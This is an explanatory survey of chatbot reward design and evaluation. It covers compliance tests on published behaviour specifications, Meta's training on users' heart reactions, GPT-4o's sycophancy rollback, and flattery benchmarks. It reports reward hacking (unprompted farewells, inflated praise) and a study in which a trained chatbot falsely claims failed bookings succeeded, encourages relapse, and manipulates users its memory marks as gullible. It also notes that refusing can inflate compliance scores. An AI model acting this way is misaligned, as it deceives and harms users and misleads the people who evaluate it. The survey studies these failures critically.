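The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two rates, so it weights unsafe replies and needless refusals equally. A model with no safety training scores higher on it than the one trained on human safety ratings. But if both rates apply to equal numbers of requests, a developer who thinks an unsafe reply is more than about 4.5 times as bad as a needless refusal should prefer the model trained on human ratings, which produced no unsafe replies in this test.

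With rule-based rewards, a reward model no longer has to infer the policy from comparisons, but the grader still has to interpret each statement. The largest grader was right 94% of the time and the smallest only 44%, below the 50% expected by chance. Even the 94% may be too high, because Mu and colleagues measured it on the same replies they had used to refine the instructions.

### Published behaviour documents

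OpenAI and Anthropic now publish long documents on how their models should behave: OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, extracted 572 separate rules from the two documents, about 25 times as many as Sparrow had.

*SpecEval* (2025) was an early attempt to measure whether models comply with their developers' documents. It turned the documents into test cases and used language models as judges. Anthropic's models did best, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaging 84% on Anthropic's constitution. The study concentrates on cases where the same model writes the replies and judges them. This tests whether a developer's document, model and judge are consistent, but the judge may overlook a fault it shares with the writer.

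Rhodes and Singer did not use any of the models they tested as judges. They used 397 rules, most of them from the two developers' documents and the rest from regulations and similar texts. Each rule had four prompts: a direct request, a realistic scenario, a borderline case and an attempt to pressure the model into a violation. Serious rules counted for more in the score, and a score of 1 means full compliance. The eight models scored between 0.55 and 0.88.

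Changing the judge shifted one model's score by as much as 0.22 but didn't change the models' ranking. The study is therefore much better evidence of how the models rank on compliance than of how often each one complies. Any bound on a model's failure rate would have to allow for judge error of this size.

The scores also leave out some of the documents' requirements. The test covers only rules that a model could keep or break in a single reply or action. Rhodes and Singer excluded another 88 rules because testing them would have meant asking for prohibited content. Prompts that a model declines to answer don't count toward its score, so a model can raise its score by refusing whenever it would otherwise break a rule.

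### Readable rules and learned behaviour

Written rules help people find faults. Testers whom Glaese and colleagues asked to break a specific rule succeeded more often than testers who looked for harm in general. The difference was especially large for financial advice, even though the general instructions listed it as an example. Separate rules also let the researchers see that training had failed on medical advice, which they could not have seen from the overall violation rate of 8%.

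People can also dispute a written rule without knowing anything about neural networks. A doctor can read the medical rule and object that it forbids sound advice, an objection nobody could raise by inspecting the weights of a reward model. Developers have to retrain the chatbot after changing a rule, but the change itself is comparatively easy. If each rule has separate ratings, they can change how much a rule counts without collecting the ratings again, and if a language model is the grader, they can rewrite the rule itself and relabel a few hundred examples.

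One objection is that training on written rules does not guarantee that the chatbot follows them. In NJFun, the system could not take an action that had been removed from its table, whereas Sparrow's rules only changed a score, and violations of five rules did not fall. A published document describing what a developer wants can create the same false confidence on a larger scale, because readers may assume that the model behaves as described.

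Rhodes and Singer's results give some support to this objection. After adjusting for how hard each document is to follow, they could not show that models comply better with their own developer's document than with a competitor's. Training on a document may still have an effect, since the two documents may ask for many of the same things and the test could have missed a small advantage. But the existence of a written rule that a developer trained on is weak evidence that its model obeys the rule. A user who wants to know whether a chatbot will give medical advice needs to know how often it broke the rule against doing so, who judged the replies, and how hard the testers tried to cause a violation.

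## Meta's chatbot trained on users' Love reactions

Sparrow's raters followed instructions that researchers had written. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that such raters may not want what ordinary users want, and they train a chatbot, Meta AI, on its users' reactions. Users can press and hold a reply to give it a heart, called a Love reaction.

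### Turning hearts into a reward

Users give hearts to about 0.1% of replies. Han and colleagues chose hearts over thumbs-up because hearts were more closely associated with users coming back. A heart rate ten percentage points higher on a user's first day was associated with 8% higher odds of using the chatbot in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. Part of this association may exist because people who already like the chatbot both give hearts and return.

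The reward model was trained on one million replies, each with up to ten turns of the preceding conversation and a label for whether the user had given it a heart. Replies with hearts made up 10% of these examples, a hundred times their real share, so that the model had enough of them to learn from. The extra hearts inflate the model's estimates of the probability that a reply gets a heart. If the selection was otherwise random, a score of 50% corresponds to a real chance of about 0.9%. The inflation does not change which of two replies scores higher. In a test on later conversations, replies with a heart outscored replies without one in 85% of pairs.

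The researchers knew that the reward model was poor at telling true replies from false ones and sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, which users seldom like. Filtering the training data barely helped with refusals, so the researchers relied on a separate safety reward to preserve the justified ones.

### The best-of-four loop

The policy started as a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. The researchers then trained it with three reward models at once, one each for helpfulness, safety and hearts. They made three versions, all with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. The weight on hearts was 0 for the baseline, 0.1 for the "moderate" version and 0.3 for the "aggressive" one.

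The training method is a variant of one that Xu, Helenowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Perfect Blend*, developed at Meta. It builds on RAFT, an algorithm that *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (2025) summarises as a step of imitation training on the best of several replies. In outline, the loop works like this:

1. The trainer draws a batch of prompts, some for each reward model.
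2. The current policy writes four replies to each prompt.
3. The reward model for that prompt scores all four.
4. The trainer makes the highest-scoring reply more probable, as if a person had written it as an example, and applies a KL penalty.
5. The updated policy answers the next batch.

The researchers ran about 10,000 steps. The loop can only select from replies that the policy already gives, but it can make rare ones common quite quickly. Suppose 1% of replies contain a farewell, and a farewell always gets the top score. The chance that at least one of four replies contains one is 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.9%. If the policy learned to match the selected replies exactly, farewells would rise to 3.9% after one round, 15% after two and 47% after three. Real training is much slower because each update is small, farewells don't always win, and the KL penalty and the other two rewards limit how much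 the policy changes.

Each reward model had its own prompts, so the four replies to each of the heart model's prompts were not compared for helpfulness. The helpfulness reward could limit farewells on those prompts only indirectly, through what the policy had learned on other prompts.

### More hearts, lower helpfulness scores

Meta randomly assigned users to one of the three versions and recorded at least one million prompts for each.

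| Version | Hearts compared with baseline | Replies containing "bye" | Helpfulness score | Safety violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | 0.72% | 1.53 | 11.4% |
| Moderate | +9.7% | 2.0% | 1.46 | 12.8% |
| Aggressive | +28% | 2.8% | 1.28 | 12.7% |

The first two columns of results come from the live test and the last two from fixed sets of prompts. A million prompts at the baseline rate produce about 1,000 hearts, so the moderate version gained about 97 hearts per million prompts and the aggressive version about 280. The 95% interval runs from 0.7% to 18.7% for the moderate version and from 18.7% to 37.4% for the aggressive one. These intervals assume that every prompt is independent, but one user can send many prompts, and some users give hearts far more readily than others. If this dependence increased the variance by only 17%, the moderate version's interval would include zero,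 while the aggressive version's gain is much more secure.

The paper's introduction claims an increase of up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", and its conclusion makes a similar claim. But its summary of the experiment reports that helpfulness fell by about 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one, which produced the 28% increase. The claim is at best roughly true of the moderate version.

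The percentages are also hard to interpret because a preference score has no natural zero. If every score were 10 points higher, the same 0.25-point fall, from 1.53 to 1.28, would be only about 2%. The difference in points is more meaningful because, under the formula that turned Sparrow's ratings into scores, it corresponds to preferring the baseline's reply about 56% of the time, if the gap is the same on every prompt. For the moderate version, the figure is about 52%.

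### Why the chatbot said goodbye

Han and colleagues traced the farewells to the training data. People often give a heart as they finish a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. For example, someone who gets help with a difficult letter might thank the chatbot and put a heart on its reply, "You're welcome, bye!" The heart is probably for the help with the letter, but in the training data it labels the farewell.

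The reward model correctly learned that farewells predict hearts. Training then made the chatbot say goodbye more often, including to people who were not leaving. In one conversation, the aggressive version kept saying goodbye to a user who repeatedly typed gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, whereas Saleh and colleagues' reward had encouraged questions.

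Farewells probably explain little of the rise in hearts. If "bye" doubles a reply's chance of a heart, raising the share of such replies from 0.72% to 2.8% multiplies the overall heart rate by 1.028/1.0072, an increase of about 2%. This estimate is not from the paper. To account for the whole 28% rise, a reply containing "bye" would have to be about 16 times as likely as other replies to get a heart.

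Counting only the word "bye" misses some farewells. In another of the paper's examples, a user greets the chatbot, and a version trained on hearts replies that it was nice chatting and wishes them a wonderful day. The researchers present this reply as a probable hack, but it doesn't contain "bye". On the other hand, the 2% could be too high, because an unwanted goodbye may well earn fewer hearts than one at the natural end of a conversation.

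The rest of the increase could come from tone, from real satisfaction, or from hacks that nobody noticed. The trained versions wrote more cheerfully and used more exclamation marks, but their replies hardly changed in length. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where a warmer tone may be part of what people want. The test included no survey of whether users found the conversations helpful, so its results cannot separate these explanations.

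### What counts as reward hacking

To decide whether a behaviour is reward hacking, researchers compare the true reward, which measures what the designers care about, with a proxy reward, which the designers can compute. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward.

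Very few proxies meet this standard, and even one that ranks every reply correctly can fail. Suppose a useful answer has a true value of 10, a friendly remark 1 and a curt reply 0, and the proxy scores them 3, 2 and 0, which keeps them in the same order. A policy that gives useful answers half the time and curt replies the other half has a true value of 5 and a proxy score of 1.5. A policy that makes only friendly remarks has a higher proxy score, 2, but a true value of 1. Skalse and colleagues show that, if a policy may mix replies in any proportion, a proxy can be unhackable only if it is equivalent to the true reward or one of the two rewards is constant.

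Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a definition of reward hacking that is easier to apply. The proxy and the true reward must be correlated under a base policy, and reward hacking occurs if a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In one simulation, a few automated cars are trained to help manage traffic, with average speed as the proxy. Higher speeds go with shorter journeys in ordinary traffic, but the trained cars block the on-ramps, which keeps motorway traffic fast and leaves other drivers stuck.

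Whether Meta's experiment fits this definition depends on what Meta wanted. If it wanted more hearts, the training succeeded. If it wanted a higher helpfulness score, the aggressive version fits, because Han and colleagues found that hearts and helpfulness generally went together, yet this version scored below the baseline on helpfulness. If it wanted lasting satisfaction, we can't tell, because nobody measured it.

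### A good predictor can be an unsafe target

The researchers had good evidence that their reward model could predict hearts. They used it to score ten earlier versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts, and found a correlation of 0.95 between the average scores and the changes in hearts in live tests. They concluded that they could tell in advance whether "an arbitrary new LLM" would raise or lower the rate of hearts.

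Nobody had trained those ten versions directly on Love reactions, so they had no particular tendency to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Training on the reward model's score creates that tendency, because it favours anything that raises the score, including behaviour the ten versions hardly ever showed. A developer who has checked a reward model on ordinary chatbots therefore still has to check it on chatbots trained to raise its score.

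The reward model did reasonably well on that second check. The moderate version raised its average score by 18% and live hearts by 9.7%, while the aggressive version raised them by 33% and 28%. The link between hearts and a good conversation was weaker, and the correlation of 0.95 did not measure it.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a bound that shows how a good predictor loses its value under training:

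gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) · [gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

The gains are in standard deviations under the base policy, and r is the correlation between proxy and true reward under that policy. The last term, χ², measures how far the new policy differs from the base policy. It is 1 if the new policy's replies are, on average, twice as probable as they were under the base policy.

Suppose that r is 0.95 and training raises the proxy by 0.5. If χ² is 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.20. If χ² is 4, the bound is −0.13, so the true reward may have fallen. If r is 0.5, no gain is guaranteed even when χ² is 1. Applying the bound to Meta's chatbot would require the correlation between hearts and real satisfaction across individual replies. The 0.95 is a correlation between heart scores and heart rates across ten chatbots, so it can't be used as r.

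For whole conversations, χ² must also cover the situations that the replies lead to, because small changes to each reply can produce a very different conversation. Laidlaw and colleagues tested the simpler case of single replies, using a large reward model to represent the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The true reward fell from 16.4 to 9.2 without a penalty, but rose to 16.8 with a KL penalty and 16.9 with a penalty based on χ².

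### A constraint in place of a weighted sum

Han and colleagues suggest that future training should optimize for Love reactions only among replies with a high helpfulness score. They expect the helpfulness model to accept a chatbot's goodbye when the user is leaving, but to reject repeated goodbyes.

Suppose a user says hello. A farewell scores 0.4 for helpfulness and 0.9 for hearts, while a greeting scores 0.6 and 0.3. With weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for hearts, the farewell totals 0.55 and the greeting 0.51, so the trainer picks the farewell. If replies must score at least 0.5 for helpfulness, the trainer picks the greeting, however many hearts the farewell earns.

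Xu and colleagues had already argued against fixed weights in general. They note that a mixture of 90% helpfulness and 10% harmlessness may work well for ordinary requests but can produce risky replies to dangerous ones. In their method, simple programs or judge models first mark each reply as acceptable or not. The version closest to Meta's loop then trains only on acceptable replies with high rewards. Meta used a variant of this framework, but without the helpfulness constraint its researchers now propose.

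The constraint would need a threshold. At 0.4, the farewell in the example above would pass and score highest. At a very high threshold, the heart reward would have almost no influence. The constraint would also depend on the helpfulness model, whose mistakes training could exploit. *ReCode* (2025) applies a similar idea to programming, where a learned score for the quality of the reasoning counts only if the program passes its tests. Running a program is a more dependable check than using a network to judge whether a reply is helpful.

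Even a perfect helpfulness model would catch only the hacks that make a reply unhelpful. A useful answer that also flatters the user could pass. So could a series of replies that are each helpful but together encourage someone to rely on the chatbot too much. Laidlaw and colleagues object more generally that constraints only shift the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying the constraints.

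The constraint also would not guarantee anything about the finished chatbot, since it only removes bad examples from training. A run-time check could withhold every reply below the threshold, but this would guarantee only that the helpfulness model rates the remaining replies highly, not that they are helpful.

### Later training on user reactions

Developers can use reactions other than hearts. *WildReward* (2026) builds reward models from what users write after a chatbot's reply. Its labelling instructions don't treat a further question as approval. They class "Okay, next question" as unclear, and the labeller may then judge the reply itself, so some labels reflect the labeller's opinion more than the user's.

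Researchers at Meta were later more cautious about reactions. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of a model for chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The researchers tried to predict several reactions, including hearts, and judged the predictions unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, and the researchers compare the result to the flattery that OpenAI found in ChatGPT. Users also often saved their thumbs-up for the final answer instead of giving one to an early clarifying question, which taught the reward model to prefer long answers over clarifying questions.

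Nie and colleagues still use predictions of two reactions, thumbs-up and continuing the conversation, to help choose replies for imitation training. This resembles Meta's best-of-four loop, but they choose the replies once for each new version instead of at every step. They also watch for signs of excessive optimisation. With the twelfth version, the reward model's preference for the new replies reached 70.7% on user traffic but fell to 43.7% on internal traffic, and use per active user fell by 2.9%. They now try to keep this preference below 65%. That limit is based on only a few releases and one clear failure, and it is meant to protect engagement, which need not be good for users.

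Another approach is to predict many reactions at once. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* with Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where most of them work. Their network predicts 39 signals, such as whether the user will voice an insight, complain or return another day. They combined 26 of these signals using hand-chosen weights.

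In simulations, rewarding only the user's agreement produced 95% of the combined reward's gain in predicted return visits. But simulated users wrote shorter messages and expressed fewer insights. They also showed less distress, which the researchers attribute to users disclosing less, so a developer who tracked only return visits and distress would have seen both improve.

The simulations also showed that a reward can work for choosing replies but fail as a training target. When Zhu and colleagues used the combined reward to pick the best of 64 replies, predicted return visits rose by 3.7 percentage points and users expressed more insights. When they trained a model on the same reward with GRPO, predicted return visits rose by 7.4 points, but replies grew from 116 to 253 words without adding much content. Users expressed fewer insights and disengaged more often.

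For the live test, the researchers used a gentler method, which trained the chatbot on pairs of high- and low-scoring replies. Over three weeks, with about 6,700 users in each group, the share who returned the next day rose by 2.15 points and the share who returned after a week by 2.6 points. Users also expressed more insight, appreciation and positive feeling. This evidence is stronger than the simulations because it comes from real people. But return visits and all three behaviours were part of the reward, and the researchers did not measure whether users' depression improved.

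## GPT-4o's flattery and the harms that average scores hide

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. As with Meta's chatbot, users' reactions were part of the reward. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, calls the replies "overly supportive but disingenuous" and says 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. A longer account published on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

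### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI tests many small changes to training separately, combines them into one model, and evaluates that model before launch. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the existing rewards for qualities such as correctness and safety.

OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward, which had kept flattery in check. An invented example shows how changes that look harmless separately could together favour flattery. Suppose the main reward scores an honest reply 0.20 higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the total score by 0.08 in favour of the flattering reply. The honest reply still wins by 0.04 with any two of the changes, but loses by 0.04 with all three.

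The thumbs ratings plausibly caused much of the flattery, but OpenAI has not established this. It calls its explanation an "early assessment", and neither of its two accounts mentions retraining the model without the ratings, which would show how much they contributed. OpenAI first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, then attributed the flattery to several changes in its second account. It had also seen memory make flattery worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally.

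### How the update passed its tests

The automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update in a live trial seemed to like it. But these trials count thumbs ratings, among other things, and the new reward also used thumbs ratings, so a model trained on it should do well in them. Li and colleagues' length test had similarly overlapped with their reward.

Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style, but they did not explicitly report flattery. No launch test measured flattery, although OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Research on emotional reliance was under way but was not yet part of the launch process. The safety tests that could stop a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users.

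OpenAI launched the update with favourable numbers, despite a few testers' negative impressions. The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had made the problem clear. That night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to add flattery tests and to block launches over such behaviour even when user trials look good.

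### Training a chatbot for approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled experiment, which OpenAI's accounts lack. They took a small Llama 3 model that already had safety training and rewarded it only for the approval of simulated users. They trained it with Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings because it learns from single examples marked good or bad. In each round, the chatbot talked to the simulated users, and the trainer kept the best- and worst-rated conversations. KTO then made replies like those in the best-rated conversations more probable and replies like those in the worst-rated less probable.

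They used four settings:

| Setting | The simulated user | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants to do something harmful, such as take heroin again | To encourage it |
| Booking | Asks for a booking, but cannot see that the booking tool has failed | To claim success, ignore the error or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to do something harmful | To leave out the risks |
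| Politics | Reveals an opinion in a question | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The original model behaved well almost everywhere except in some advice conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. In the booking setting, the tool returned an error with an instruction not to give false information, but the trained chatbot still said the booking had succeeded. A confirmation flag like the one proposed for NJFun would not have prevented this false claim.

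In these first runs, every simulated user rewarded the harmful replies. Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy setting so that only 2% of users did and the other 98% preferred sound advice. The chatbot also received a note about each user's history and character, much like the memory in commercial chatbots. After training, it encouraged harmful behaviour in the 2% and gave the others appropriate advice.

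The researchers wrote two nearly identical cases to illustrate the difference. In both, a chef called Mateo says he has shouted at his sous-chef and snapped at his wife, and wants to control his anger. When the note describes him as independent, the chatbot praises his courage and offers to explore the causes. When it describes him as gullible, the chatbot blames his staff and family and tells him to assert his dominance.

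Because the note is part of the state, the policy with the highest expected reward gives each user the reply that this user rewards most. Feedback from the 98% therefore doesn't stop the chatbot from encouraging harm among the 2%. If the chatbot could not tell users apart, encouraging harm would please 2 users in 100 and displease 98, so training would favour sound advice. Memory lets a chatbot treat users differently, so memory's possible role in the GPT-4o update is worth investigating, although OpenAI reports no such targeting.

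In further runs with half the users open to manipulation, the chatbot could also learn to recognise them from small differences in their opening messages, or from their second message when the openings did not differ. This was sometimes a little harder to learn. Paid raters are less exposed to such targeting, because the model generally has no information about the person who will rate its reply.

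The users were simulated, so the results, like those for the negotiating agents, may not carry over to people. Williams and colleagues reply that their argument requires only a small share of real users to reward harmful replies. That assumption seems reasonable, but the experiment does not show how large the share is, or how easily a commercial chatbot could recognise those users.

### Remedies that moved the problem

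Williams and colleagues first tried to prevent the harm by mixing in examples from standard safety training. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harm.

They then had another language model veto harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but no version of the veto worked best in every setting. In the therapy and politics settings, the chatbot could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that the veto model had passed. In the booking setting, vetoes stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but it learned to discourage people from making them. One user wanted a weekend pass for a film festival and worried that reading subtitles would be tiring. After the tool failed, the chatbot agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first. A user would eventually discover a false booking, but might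 never suspect this advice.

Public tests also missed most of the harm. The researchers used two tests of flattery and one of toxic language, and higher scores are worse on all three. The original model scored 0.14, 0.31 and 0.12, and the chatbot that manipulated 2% of its users scored slightly better, at 0.13, 0.30 and 0.10. A therapy chatbot trained with the extra safety data scored 0.06, 0.24 and 0.04, so it looked safer than the original model even though it still encouraged harm.

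Judge models reading the chatbot's actual replies did better when the harm was obvious, as in the therapy and politics settings, but often missed it in the other two. They also needed conversations like those used in training, and an outside tester who doesn't know what those looked like may never supply the cue that triggers the behaviour.

### Two per cent of users, every time

Suppose a chatbot gives harmful replies in every conversation with 2% of its users and never with the rest. If everyone uses it equally often, the average rate of harmful conversations is

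0.02 × 100% + 0.98 × 0% = 2%

A chatbot that fails in every conversation with 2% of its users has the same average failure rate as one that fails in a random 2% of everyone's conversations. If each user has 50 conversations, the random failures reach about 64% of users, usually once or twice each, while the targeted failures reach only 2% of users but occur in all 50 of their conversations.

Testers can distinguish these patterns by sampling at least two conversations from each user. If failures are random, a user whose first conversation went wrong has a 2% chance of the second going wrong too, compared with 100% if the failures are targeted.

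The sample also has to include the affected users. A random sample of 100 people has a 13% chance of containing none of them, and it takes 149 people to bring that chance below 5%. Measuring the chatbot's safety for this group with a bound of about 1% requires 300 conversations with its members, and a random sample would need about 15,000 conversations to include that many. If the developer knows which users are at risk, sampling them directly takes far fewer conversations.

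Often the developer won't know. One option is to send the same message with different user histories, as in Mateo's case, and look for replies that change in harmful ways. Another is to find the users with the most failures and test them again. If 2% of conversations fail at random and 1,000 users each have ten conversations, about 16 users will have two or more failures. In new conversations, those users' failure rate should return to 2%, while targeted users will keep receiving harmful replies.

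The harm can even look like an improvement in live trials that measure user approval. If targeted users give a thumbs-up to 90% of replies instead of 50%, and nobody else's ratings change, the overall approval rate rises by 0.8 percentage points.

Averages over turns can hide harm too. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of ChatGPT, found that conversations with nearly the same overall intensity of a behaviour could develop very differently. If a rater scores flattery at 3, 3, 3 and 3 in one conversation and 1, 2, 4 and 5 in another, both average 3, but the flattery is getting worse only in the second.

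### OpenAI's tests for distress and reliance

The users most at risk from a flattering chatbot may make up much less than 2% of all users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show possible heightened attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI announced that month that ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so these shares come to about 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people, with some overlap. A random sample of 1,000 users has a 22% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 0.15% of users.

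OpenAI therefore tests difficult cases separately. It compared an updated GPT-5, released on 3 October, with the August version and with GPT-4o:

| Measure | Psychosis, mania and delusions | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable replies in automated tests, August to October | 27% to 92% | 77% to 91% | 50% to 97% |
| Estimated fall in undesired replies in real use | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
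| Fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |

OpenAI designed these tests itself. According to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), language models graded the automated tests, and the company built the new tests around cases where its existing models had not given ideal replies. This choice puts the older model at a disadvantage. Suppose two models each fail independently on a tenth of difficult cases. On a test containing only the first model's failures, the first scores 0% and the second about 90%, even though they are equally safe.

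The selection could explain part of the apparent improvement. In the automated test for psychosis, mania and delusions, unacceptable replies fell by about 89%, compared with an estimated 65% in real use. For emotional reliance, they fell by 94% in the test and about 80% in real use. The estimates for real use are also uncertain, because OpenAI has to detect these rare conversations before it can judge the replies, and it says that small changes in method can alter the numbers considerably.

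The clinicians' ratings are a useful check because they don't rely on a judge model. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies and agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. For example, if two clinicians each independently called 80% of replies acceptable, they would agree on 68%. Still, the clinicians found fewer undesired replies than with GPT-4o in all three areas, so the improvement probably isn't just an artefact of automated grading.

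These tests measure whether replies comply with OpenAI's policies. They do not show whether users became less dependent on ChatGPT.

### Risk that builds up over a conversation

OpenAI had already named long conversations as a weak point of its safeguards. In October 2025, it reported that its latest models remained more than 95% reliable in long conversations chosen because they were likely to cause failures, but it did not say how many conversations it had tested. OpenAI tested its next release, GPT-5.1, on a harder set, which it said typically used very long conversations whose earlier turns contained bad replies from past models.

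A message can also be harmless by itself but dangerous in context, for example when someone who has spoken of hurting another person later asks an ordinary-sounding question. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT became better at recognizing such patterns in long conversations. Safe responses improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases involving harm to others. These figures are hard to interpret without the starting rates, because a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30%, which would leave most replies unsafe, or from 60% to 90%.

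The same update gave ChatGPT short notes on serious risks that came up in earlier conversations. With GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI reports improvements of 39% for suicide and self-harm and 52% for harm to others when the risk spans several conversations. A chatbot can use notes about a user's vulnerability to reply more carefully or, as in Williams and colleagues' experiment, to choose whom to manipulate, depending on what its training rewards.

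OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company's newest flagship model improves further on conversations in which typically no single message reveals the danger, and that it handles emotional reliance among users under 18 better. Both results again come from OpenAI's own difficult cases, and the company warns that they do not estimate how often the model fails in ordinary use.

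### Flattery scores in 2026

In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), who work outside the large AI companies, tested eight recent models for flattery. A simulated user put gradual pressure on each model over five messages and five replies. A judge model scored each conversation separately for flattery and for coldness, which here means ignoring or distorting what the user has shared, or overriding the user's choices.

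With ordinary instructions, the models failed the flattery test in 26.2% to 64.4% of scenarios. About a third of these failures were severe. The researchers also tried telling the models to put accuracy first, and for some models wrote a third set of instructions that asked for both accuracy and warmth. The results for two of the models were:

| Instructions | Gemini 3.8 Flash: flattery | Gemini 3.8 Flash: coldness | GPT-6 Astra: flattery | GPT-6 Astra: coldness |
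|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| Accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| Accuracy and warmth | 24.9% | 0.9% | 8.2% | at most 0.9% |

A developer who measured only flattery would choose the second set of instructions and might not notice that the chatbot had become dismissive. The third set avoids most of this problem, but the researchers wrote it with their own scoring rules in mind, so it may do worse on other tests.

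Flattery was concentrated later in the conversation. Of the failures that the judge cited, 94% came after the first of the five replies, compared with the 80% expected if failures were spread evenly. This is partly because the simulated user is designed to increase the pressure. A test with a single message would have missed nearly all of these failures. *SPINE* (2026) extends such tests to as many as 25 turns, with each challenge written in response to the model's last reply.

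In Pulipaka and colleagues' test, Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote the first drafts of the scenarios, one DeepSeek model played the user, and a small GLM model graded the conversations. The researchers produced two candidates for each scenario and preferred the one on which another model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, failed. That model was also among the eight they tested, so its score of 42.3% is probably too high. Because they favored difficult scenarios, none of the scores estimates how often people encounter flattery in everyday use.

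The judge's flattery scores agreed with human ratings about as well as people's ratings agreed with one another. Its agreement with people was 0.63 on conversations held back for testing, compared with 0.60 between people, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Even a careful test may not show how a model behaves in the product people use. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* found large differences between ChatGPT's behaviour in the chat interface and its behaviour through the API, which automated tests normally use. In the chat interface, GPT-5 flattered users less than GPT-4o did, but the audit still found substantial levels of harmful behaviour.

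### Can flattery be specified?

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes a flattering model as one that single-mindedly pursues human approval. This is close to what people mean by the word, but nobody can read a model's aim from a transcript, so a specification has to use something observable instead.

The easiest substitute to check is whether a chatbot abandons a correct answer under pressure. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) describes a test for this called SycEval. The chatbot answers a question with a known answer, the user disputes it, and the test counts changes from right to wrong. This fault is real, but the test doesn't cover questions without a known answer. It would miss most of what OpenAI described in GPT-4o, such as fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions.

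A chatbot could also pass by never changing its position, so Pulipaka and colleagues include a rule that it must do so when the user supplies good evidence. None of their eight models broke this rule, so a refusal to change position does not explain their low flattery scores under the accuracy instructions. Flattery is harder to tell apart from reasonable revision in debates with no settled answer. *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) measures how soon and how often a model changes its stance in such debates, but a change may be a reasonable response to a good argument.

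Another observable sign is praise that doesn't depend on quality. A tester could submit a good essay and a poor one, and if the chatbot gives both 9 out of 10, its praise is worthless. But a test that only compares the two marks can miss inflation. If the essays deserve 7 and 4 and the chatbot gives them 9 and 6, the difference between them is still correct. Detecting the inflation requires an independent standard, such as marks from several teachers, who will not always agree.

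AI advice about personal conflicts can also be judged against human responses. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites research by Cheng and others in which AI systems approved of users' actions more often than people did, even when the actions were unsafe or unethical. This comparison means researchers don't have to decide how much approval is right, although people flatter one another too. Tests of this kind can also penalise ordinary sympathy. Pulipaka and colleagues criticise an earlier test, ELEPHANT, for treating acknowledgement of a user's feelings as a sign of flattery.

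Alternatively, researchers can ask raters about several aspects of flattery and combine the answers. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) does this with eight questions, which people answered about conversations with chatbots. The researchers then used three language models to answer the same questions about 838 conversations. The measure is repeatable, but it depends on what raters perceive as flattery, so it may miss flattery subtle enough to seem sincere.

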